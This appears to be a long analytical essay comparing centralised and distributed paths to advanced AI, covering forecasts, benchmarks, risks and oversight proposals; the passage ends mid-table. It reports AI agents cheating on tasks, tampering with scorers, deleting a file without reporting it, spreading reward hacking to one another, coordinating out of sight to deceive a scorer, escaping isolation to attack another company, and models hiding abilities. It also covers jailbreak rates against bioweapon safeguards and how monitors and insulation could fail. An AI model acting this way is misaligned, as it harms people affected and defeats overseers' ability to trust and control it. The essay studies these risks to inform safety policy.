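Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, debated this question with Yudkowsky in late 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, though he gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, so people would notice a four-year doubling well before the fastest growth arrived.

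His main argument was that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier. The worse version would still have been useful, so people would have seen its effects. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky replied that progress can surprise people even if it looks gradual in hindsight, once they know what to measure. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the same rate of growth later takes it from 66 to 200 and transforms society.

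He also doubted that economic output would provide the warning. Regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy without stopping a laboratory from developing a dangerous system, and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. Some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, also have no useful weaker version that comes first.

They argued at length about chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky pointed out that a fairly modest change in brains had led to language, science and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so large gains were available once it began to favour related skills. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but most companies would have made such an obvious improvement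 much earlier. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain had evolved for tasks such as making hand axes and turned out to be general enough to design nuclear plants.

Christiano's case is stronger on this point when applied to AI research. Developers have been trying hard to automate research and already use imperfect systems for it, so they are unlikely to have overlooked an easy change that would make their models ten times better at it. But Yudkowsky's point about measurement still holds. Gradual progress gives useful warning only if people see the intermediate systems and understand what they imply. Competition on the distributed route encourages companies to release those systems, whereas on the centralised route perhaps only the company's staff have seen them.

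### How often past technologies jumped

Christiano's case relies partly on the history of technology, which the research group AI Impacts studied in more detail. Katja Grace describes the results in *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020). Her team looked at 37 technological trends, such as building height and the speed of transatlantic messages. They calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. They counted a jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity, and called it robust if it was clearly outside any plausible extension of the past trend.

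| Size and clarity of the jump | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Robust, over 100 years of progress | 10 |
| Robust, 10 to 100 years of progress | 5 |
| At least 10 years of progress, but with an unclear past trend | 48 |

The ten largest jumps include the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and a superconductor from 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Three of the ten set records for size: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge. Builders can sometimes break such records by spending far more than anyone has before. A very large AI training run could cause a similar jump.

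The study shows that sudden jumps happen, but not how often to expect one in an ordinary technology. The team chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, so the share of trends with a jump is at best an upper limit on that rate. The example of nuclear weapons supports Yudkowsky's view that a technology can arrive without a useful weaker version first. But the team found few clear jumps, even in a collection chosen partly to find them, which supports Christiano's view that jumps are unusual.

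By this standard, a doubling of Anthropic's pace is not a discontinuity, because a company that makes two years of progress in one year is only one year ahead of its old trend. But ten years is a very demanding standard for AI. At the growth rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, ten years of progress would multiply effective compute by about 30 billion, and AI could change the world without a jump of that size.

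### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check its methods against. Expert opinion is also unstable. In large surveys a year apart, the median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Asking the same question in a different way can change the answer by ten to fifteen years.

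Shorter-range forecasts provide a better test. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other events. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gives median estimates of 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. When respondents assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 per cent.

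This threefold speed-up has not happened yet, and METR's estimate of a doubling at one company is well short of it. Once the survey's experts and superforecasters assumed AI could do month-long projects, they gave fairly similar answers about the speed of progress, but they disagreed about its effects. The experts' median chance of each extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling in a year, was over 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Assuming a threefold speed-up did not close the gap.

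Forecasts made closer to the event have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, with AI agents succeeding half the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. By August he had concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. The length of tasks that models could do was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

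*AI 2027* describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, and the team behind it had a similar experience. In late 2025, one member thought progress was running somewhat behind the scenario. The team updated its forecasting model in August 2026, and even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had reached exactly that level, five months ahead of the scenario.

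Some people did see signs of the change. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged in spring 2026 that Anthropic might be starting an acceleration, but it was too early to tell because the evidence was one strong model, which an unusually large increase in training compute might explain. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, and Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that other people were surprised.

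In this record, AI was visibly helping with research before it had a large effect, which supports Christiano's view that weaker systems come first. The record also supports Yudkowsky's doubt that such systems help forecasters much, because specialists who were watching for an acceleration still underestimated it within three months. Their error may be smaller than it looks, since METR's range begins at about 1.3, and Greenblatt's forecast was right if AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.3-fold speed-up.

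The new forecasts also depend heavily on a few observations about one company. Lifland and colleagues now expect that by sometime in 2027, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median date was later, because the two speed-ups together implied slower growth than was typical of those runs.

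In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of when AI will be able to do all AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. He changed his view substantially on the first question and moderately on the second. In an earlier version, he argued that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims about a shortage of experiments, but not a shortage that appears later. A forecast that extends the recent trend without separating the two questions could therefore be accurate for 2027 but not for 2028.

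### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores in November were very different:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
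|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not applicable |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz gives these figures in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, both from November 2026. ARC Prize verified the perfect score.

Steady improvement could produce a rise of almost 80 percentage points in eight months, even though such a rise looks like a discontinuity. Suppose a model starts at 1 per cent and its log-odds, the scale that Mertens and colleagues used, rise by the same amount each month until it reaches 79 per cent after eight months. Its score would be only about 8 per cent after three months, but 46 per cent after six. Because steady progress changes a percentage score much less near the bottom of the scale than in the middle, a score under 1 per cent in March could not show whether models were a few months or many years from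 solving the test.

AI Impacts' method cannot settle the question either, because a new test has no earlier trend to extend. A forecaster would need scores from the months in between to tell a jump from a steady rise, and preferably a version of the test with easier tasks that weaker models could sometimes solve.

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, so an improvement in how people set up a model can look like an improvement in the model itself. Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on the standard setup, which allows the fairer comparison. Two developers had made very large gains by the same month, so the result isn't evidence that one company was pulling away from the rest.

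### What researchers expected companies to keep private

How much warning outsiders get depends on whether companies release models that can do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them about this in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

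According to the study's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The researchers used Claude to sort the answers for this count, and the sample was not random, so the participants' reasons are more useful than the percentages.

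The most common reason for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing the models would help competitors. Another, raised in ten, was that companies have limited computing power and might gain more by using it for research than for serving customers. The danger that others would copy or misuse the models came up in six. The main reason given for releasing models was the need for revenue and investment, which came up in ten interviews. One researcher described a compromise in which a company keeps its largest model private and sells smaller ones trained on that model's output. Outsiders would then see regular releases without learning how good the best model was.

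The researchers at leading companies mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough to automate research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased results, which is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but people who expect fast progress are also more likely to join such companies.

Events since then have partly confirmed the expectation of secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI still sell very capable models, but both also have stronger ones that the public cannot use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. If they do, safety may be a more important reason than the interviews suggested,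 but the effect on outside forecasters would be the same.

### How a group of agents can change abruptly

Even with complete openness about individual models, general ability could emerge unexpectedly. On the patchwork hypothesis, it could come from many limited agents working together, and *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) shows mathematically how such coordination could begin suddenly.

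In the model, agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gains 3. If only one goes, it gains 6 and the other gains 2, an average of 4. Agents without roles settle on a mixture of choices in which they gain an average of 2.5, so each would gain an extra 1.5 on average if they divided the roles.

Each agent has a record of its past choices, and its partner gets a noisy view of how their records compare. The agent that seems to have gone more often goes again and the other defers, without anyone assigning these roles. Each choice is then added to the record, which slowly fades.

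Whether roles emerge depends on the loop gain, which is the product of how long the records last, how well agents interpret them, how clearly agents can see them, and how strongly convention links records to roles. Chance differences between agents fade if the loop gain is below 1. If it is above 1, these differences grow until some agents regularly go and others regularly defer.

Suppose the loop gain is 0.6 when agents meet at random, and the company that runs the platform doubles it to 1.2 by pairing agents whose records are as different as possible. Stable roles now emerge although no agent's abilities have changed, so tests of individual agents would not detect the change. Agents still need some minimum ability to interpret the records, however, because better pairing can't make up for interpreting them too poorly.

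A real group of agents might divide labour in many ways, such as planner and worker or programmer and reviewer. If the conventions behind these divisions differ in strength, they take hold one after another, and an observer may be able to predict the later ones. If they are equally strong, they all take hold at once. In another case, one takes hold early, and all the others follow after a long quiet period. Puelma Touzel compares two groups that look identical during this period, so extending the trend cannot distinguish them. The remaining roles appear when the loop gain reaches 13 in one group, but only at 104 in the other.

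The platform's operator might be able to estimate which roles are close to emerging by measuring the variance of the agents' records for each kind of role. Below the threshold, this variance is proportional to 1/(1 − loop gain), so it is twice its basic level at a gain of 0.5 and ten times that level at 0.9. The method needs data on many agents, because small differences in variance can correspond to large differences in timing. The operator could instead watch for the group taking longer to settle after each disturbance, but if the operator changes the platform quickly, the group may cross the threshold before anyone can measure this.

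The result comes from equations and simulations of very simple agents. It shows that abrupt coordination is possible, but not that commercial AI agents are close to it. Even a group with stable roles would not necessarily be good at AI research. Still, the result weakens the assumption that many small contributors always produce smooth progress. The operator of a shared platform might detect the change in advance, while the firms that own the agents do not.

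### Indicators to watch

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking several imperfect signals in real time, and treats the share of AI research done by AI as the most important signal of sudden gains. It suggests that forecasters should reconsider any view that powerful AI is far away if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. Companies can best measure this share, but each has reasons not to publish it unless its rivals do too.

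The gap between internal and public models is especially hard to measure from outside. dprkay found two unreleased models on METR's graph that had the same dates as public models and appeared to be different versions of them. Their scores differed from the public versions' by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. This is little evidence about the gap for newer models that had no public version. Access to the same model can also be very unequal. In Parekh's illustration, a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory uses 31 million tokens, about ten times as many as a customer on a $200 monthly plan could use in that time.

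Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes requiring companies to make a model public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. This rule would let outsiders test each model before it could contribute to the next one.

No single indicator can identify the route, since each can be explained in other ways, but they are more informative together. For example, a growing lag would be stronger evidence of the centralised route if the leader alone had sped up and was also keeping its models private for longer.

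| Indicator | Sign of the centralised route | Sign of the distributed route | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between developers | Followers take longer to match the leader on several kinds of test | Followers stay a few months behind, and the lead changes hands | Public tests leave out private models, and followers may stay close only by copying |
| Acceleration by developer | One developer speeds up while the others keep their old pace | Several developers speed up at about the same time | A company may be catching up or adopting a rival's training method |
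| Gap between internal and public models | The leader uses its best models for research long before releasing them | Competition keeps the delay short | Companies rarely reveal the dates, and safety concerns can also cause delays |
| Publication | The leader keeps its methods secret, and rivals do not find them independently | Many groups publish important methods, and leading companies adopt them | Companies may publish only old results, while secret methods spread through staff |
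| Shares of computing power | One company gains a growing share and moves chips from customers to research | Several developers can afford large experiments | National totals hide differences between companies, and better algorithms can make up for fewer chips |

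## Comparing the risks and what oversight can do

Most of the dangers can arise on either route, but they start in different ways, so different people are in a position to stop them. If one developer pulls far ahead, its mistakes and intentions matter more than anyone else's. If many developers stay close together, more of the danger comes from competitive pressure and from what other people do with the models.

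### A flaw passed on to every successor

When a developer's AI helps build the next model, it may write the practice tasks, grade the answers and test the result. A flaw in its judgement can affect all three stages. Suppose a model has learned to prefer work that passes a test over work that is correct. It writes tasks with tests that are easy to fool, gives high marks to answers that fool them, and finds nothing wrong with a successor that has picked up the same habit.

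Such habits can at least spread within one model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Whether a successor would inherit the habit depends on how much of the successor's training the flawed model controls, and people still control much of that training.

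The shorter each generation is, the more models a flaw reaches before anyone finds it. If evaluators need three months to find a flaw and each generation takes six months, it has probably reached one or two models by then. If each generation takes a week, it has reached about a dozen. The developer could go back to the last sound model, but doing so would lose three months of fast progress.

Having separate developers gives some protection, since a flaw that starts in one company's models need not appear in another's. Distillation weakens this protection, because a company that trains its models on the leader's output may copy flaws along with skills.

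### A decisive lead over rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI could give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower its rivals without neutralising their nuclear deterrent, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would neutralise the deterrent as well, perhaps through AI that can locate every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or through a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

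A missile defence needs factories, sensors and tests, so a lead in software would have to last long enough to build it. Present leads of a few months look too short. A brief lead could matter more for a cyberweapon, which needs much less construction.

Rivals might also attack before anyone has a lead, because they expect someone else to gain one. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A government that overestimates a rival's AI could start a war over a lead the rival would never have gained.

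Competition between companies doesn't remove this danger. Five American companies could be within weeks of one another but a year ahead of every company in China, and the Chinese government might see them much as it would see a single leader.

### Power held by a few people

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one of several competing projects, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would probably become closely tied to the government, which would remove a check each might have provided on the other.

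In the worst case, a small group could seize permanent control. People who take over a country have usually needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but they would need fewer of them if AI could do those jobs. Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its users but covertly serves one person or group. Rival companies with similar expertise would have a better chance of noticing this.

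OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay from November 2026, also lists preventing concentrated power as a benefit of competition. This view suits OpenAI's commercial interests, though it matches Forethought's reasoning. But competition among three or four companies would still leave a few people in control of very powerful systems.

### Competition that cuts into safety

A developer that delays a model to test it bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone benefits from the added safety. In October 2026 the leading closed developers were only about six weeks apart on general ability, so a company could lose first place by spending two extra months on testing. A company with a year's lead could run the same tests and stay ahead.

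OpenAI had to make this choice in September, when an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The pause shows that competition doesn't always prevent caution, but losing ground to competitors is a reason a company might decide differently next time.

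Competition can improve safety too. Forethought points out that companies have reason to examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them. Customer demand helps only if customers can tell which products are safer. A single leader would still face some competitive pressure, since its teams could compete with one another and its government might be racing another country.

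### Why the least careful developer matters

Customers recently gained a way to compare developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test put 20 models through 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal gives the example of an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

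| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Suppose ten developers each handle 100,000 tasks a day. Nine have the lowest cheating rate in the table and the tenth has the highest. The nine developers' agents cheat 7,200 times a day in total, and the tenth's agents cheat 62,800 times. Eliminating cheating at all nine would reduce the overall total by only 10 per cent, while halving the tenth developer's rate would reduce it by 45 per cent.

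If a single developer handled all one million tasks, its agents would cheat either 8,000 or 628,000 times, depending on the developer. The risk of the centralised route therefore depends more on one company's standards. With many developers, the average is less extreme, but the group is more likely to include a careless one, so the average is not very reassuring if a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

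The rates are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. The tasks are also ordinary, and most cheating on them would do limited harm. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that the same models would be a bigger problem where the stakes are higher. Anthropic's August research gives that view some support, but Gray Swan's test does not measure it directly.

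"Least careful developer" is also a simplification. Google made both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, but Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent of runs. A company's cheaper or older products can be its weak point. CyberScoop reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found no link between cheating and a model's capability, and that its researchers blamed training methods. If they are right, a careless developer could reduce cheating without making its models less capable.

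### Misuse through wide access

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The rate was 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. Real attempts are not independent. A company can block a suspicious account, but Faisal reports that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

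An answer from a model is not enough to make a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill. But an attacker can try every available model and needs to get past the safeguards of only one. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November, attempts succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models are even harder to protect, because users can remove the safeguards with further training and the developer cannot recall the copies.

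A single leader could keep its model away from most attackers, but that would also keep it from most of the people who could use it for defence, such as those repairing software. Stealing that model would also give a thief far more than stealing one of ten similar models.

### Agents that learn bad habits from one another

Agents can pick up dangerous behaviour from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat from a teammate, 94 per cent cheated too.

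Cheating still spread after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, with 34 per cent of the agents cheating. It also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

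Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026. Faisal describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI agents in the test also escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

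All these agents belonged to one developer. This danger requires many systems but not many developers, so an automated laboratory with thousands of research agents could face it too. But it is harder to deal with when the agents have many owners, because one company can shut down all its own agents, while no one can shut down all the agents of a hundred firms. Tomašev and colleagues add the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of working out who is responsible for harm that many agents caused together.

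### Losing influence with no single failure

People could also lose control gradually, through decisions that each make sense. For example, a firm lets AI agents choose its suppliers because they get better prices. Its competitors do the same to keep up. A bank uses agents to judge the firms' loan applications, and a government office uses them to check the firms' tax returns. People end up making fewer of the decisions that matter, even though nobody decided to put AI in charge of the economy.

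Human approval can become a formality in the same way. A manager who takes five minutes to check a decision can check 96 in an eight-hour day. That is nearly all of the decisions if agents make 100 a day, but less than 1 per cent if they make 10,000, even though company rules still put the manager in charge.

Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility that agents will eventually set the objectives for the whole network. People would then find it harder to take back control. They might have lost the necessary skills, and a firm that returned to slower human decisions would lose business to competitors that did not. Governments and employers might also pay less attention to people whose work they no longer needed.

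This is the hardest of the dangers to test, because no single event would show that it had happened. The argument also assumes that people will not notice and change the rules, although they have done so with other technologies. On the centralised route, one company could hand over its own decisions just as gradually, but there would at least be a known group of people to hold responsible.

| Danger | Where it is greater | How it can arise on the other route | Who could stop it |
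|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited flaw | Centralised | Followers train on the flawed model's output | The developer, or evaluators with access to its models |
| Decisive lead | Centralised | Several companies in one country pull ahead together | Governments, and suppliers of chips and power |
| Power held by a few people | Centralised | A handful of companies hold it between them | Courts, legislatures, staff and rival developers |
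| Cuts to safety | Distributed | The leader races another country | Regulators, or developers that reach an agreement |
| Misuse | Distributed | Thieves copy the leader's model | Developers before release, and hardly anyone after they publish the weights |
| Harmful interaction | Distributed | One company runs thousands of its own agents | Whoever operates the platform |
| Gradual loss of influence | Distributed | One company leaves more of its decisions to AI | Institutions that act together |

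### Whether services would be safer

Drexler argued in 2019 that AI services would be safer than a single general agent. A service does a particular job with limited time and resources, so it has no need to pursue long-term goals or gather power. People can also test each service separately and decide how to combine them.

Using separate tools to prepare the data, train the model and test it is a good way to guard against inherited flaws, because a flaw in one tool need not affect the others. It works less well when all the tools run on the same general model, as they often do now.

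A limited task also doesn't guarantee limited methods. Agents have caused harm while doing jobs as narrow as freeing up disk space and completing a cybersecurity test. Drexler could fairly reply that a proper service also has limited permissions. In that case, safety depends on agents being unable to get past those limits, and OpenAI's agents got past theirs.

AI services do little to reduce the other dangers. One company could own them all and gain a decisive lead, or many companies could sell them with weak safeguards. If cheap, useful services are everywhere, people might also gradually hand over most decisions to them.

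### Whether competing systems would check one another

People who prefer many developers often hope that competing AI systems will keep one another in check. A company could use a rival's model to review its own model's work, and the rival would have reason to report any faults. Drexler's related argument is that collusion between AI systems is avoidable if the systems differ from one another and people control how they communicate.

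The strength of these checks depends on whether the systems miss the same faults. Suppose three models each miss 10 per cent of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three. But if half the faults each model misses are missed by all three, about one in twenty gets through, and adding a fourth model that misses those same faults hardly helps.

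Some evidence suggests that models share faults. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, models did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong when users challenged them. A model that treats a shortcut as acceptable may not report another model for taking it. Vaid's agents also copied one another's cheating without any plan to work together, so preventing secret agreements would not be enough.

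But the large differences in Gray Swan's rates suggest that models do not all share the same faults equally. A model that rarely cheats could be a useful reviewer of one that often does, although a model that is honest at a task may not be good at catching dishonesty. Such checks are most likely to work if the reviewer comes from a different developer, was not trained on the other model's output, and reports to a person instead of posting where other agents can copy what it found.

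### One Western project or several

Some proposals would put all Western work on AGI into one project. This assumes the centralised route and would help to bring it about. Forethought's research note considers the main arguments:

- **Racing.** Western companies would no longer race one another. Pooling their chips might also give the United States a larger lead over China, and so more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own resources in response, bureaucracy could slow the American project, and a government that had justified the project as a race would find it hard to stop.
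- **Security.** One project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. It would also be a more attractive target and might provoke earlier attacks. Governments could require several projects to meet high standards too.
- **Power.** One project would concentrate power much more. The government could let many companies adapt and sell its models and could set legal limits on what the project may do, but these protections would be a matter of policy. It would be easier to abandon them than to escape real competitors.

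Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It is very unsure of this, but thinks no one should be confident in the opposite view.

The case for one project depends heavily on its having a lead that it can use to pause. A project four months ahead can pause for at most four months before its rival catches up. If the merger takes up two of those months, only two remain, unless the pooled chips extend the lead. Chinese open-weight models are only a few months behind, which is a serious weakness in the case for one project.

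If progress is already distributed, merging the Western companies would not put all development into a single project, because developers in other countries and everyone working with open-weight models would continue. The West would accept the risk of concentrated power without gaining much more control over misuse.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a decisive lead. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly interfering with a training run and could go as far as attacking data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading AI powers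 are already in this position.

To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those data centres to judge what is happening there.

The proposal assumes that the project is centralised and that rivals can find and damage it in time. Chips and power supplies are hard to hide, but a sudden gain from better algorithms may not change how a data centre looks. If a company kept its fastest progress private for several months, a rival might act too late. A rival might also mistake an ordinary expansion for a bid for dominance.

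On the distributed route, a state has no single project to threaten. If useful methods come from dozens of firms in several countries, sabotaging one data centre removes little of the shared knowledge, and no government can call off the whole effort to avoid an attack. The attacking state might even damage companies whose models its own economy uses.

The paper has a separate plan for stopping terrorists and other dangerous groups. States would track advanced chips, protect the trained parameters of powerful models from theft, and make AI companies block malicious use. This plan is more relevant to wide access, but it works only while a few organisations hold the dangerous models. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, protecting them from theft is of no use, though controlling chips can still limit how many copies someone runs.

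### Rules for networks of agents

Tomašev and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, their patchwork hypothesis. Since tests of individual agents could miss what the whole network can do, they propose rules for the market where the agents trade services. Their plan has four layers: market design, basic safety for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The layers are meant to make up for one another's weaknesses, which works only if they fail for different reasons.

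The first rule is to insulate agents from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure by having them work in a controlled environment. They would get outside data through approved channels, and a person would verify code, payments and messages before these affected the real world. Records and reputations would make it easier to trace harm and avoid unreliable agents.

Monitors would look for signs that a network was becoming more capable than its members. They could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents have formed a stable, tightly connected core.

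The July incident shows that insulation can fail even when one company controls the whole environment. Human reviewers, like the manager, would also have far too many decisions to review. Shared records help people trace cheating, but Vaid's results suggest that an agent that can read them may learn to cheat. It would be safer to let investigators see the full record and agents see only what they need.

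These rules have the least effect on a single developer that keeps its best agents for its own research. Those agents have no outside customers, so no market operator can exclude them, and the developer writes its own rules. It could still use similar insulation and monitoring internally, but someone would have to persuade or require it to.

### Agreed limits on capability

In late 2026, the leading developers began to discuss limiting their own models. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed an agreement among developers. They would not go beyond a certain perplexity (another way of expressing pretraining loss) until they could better understand and monitor their models. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's essay. Each new level of capability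 would require proof of adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, which directly addresses the problem of developers cutting safety to compete. But as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

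On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic. He offered to work on shared measures and agreed that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he doubted that loss was a good basis for a limit. Developers could manipulate loss, he argued, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would push them to rely more on that stage, which has its own alignment problems.

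*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of what the measure misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) similarly criticized AI laws that assumed progress would come from ever larger pretraining runs.

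Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, studied a simple version of a perplexity limit, in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would help, but less than other ways to slow down. They point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, so a developer could train one and technically stay within the limit. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

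The proposal assumes several large developers that each train their own models and stand to gain from the others' restraint. It would work less well with a single leader, which would have no equal to bargain with and might be the only one able to measure its own models. The leader could also spend the waiting period improving its training methods, then make a sudden jump when the limit rose.

With many developers, some would refuse to join the agreement. Firms that improve other companies' models with better tools or extra training might never affect the pretraining score. A limit that held the leaders in place for six months would also let every developer less than six months behind catch up. More companies would then be ready to advance when the limit rose, which would increase the competitive pressure the agreement was supposed to relieve.

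| Proposal | Route it assumes | Main weakness on the other route |
|---|---|---|
| A single Western project | Centralised | Foreign developers and open-weight models remain outside it |
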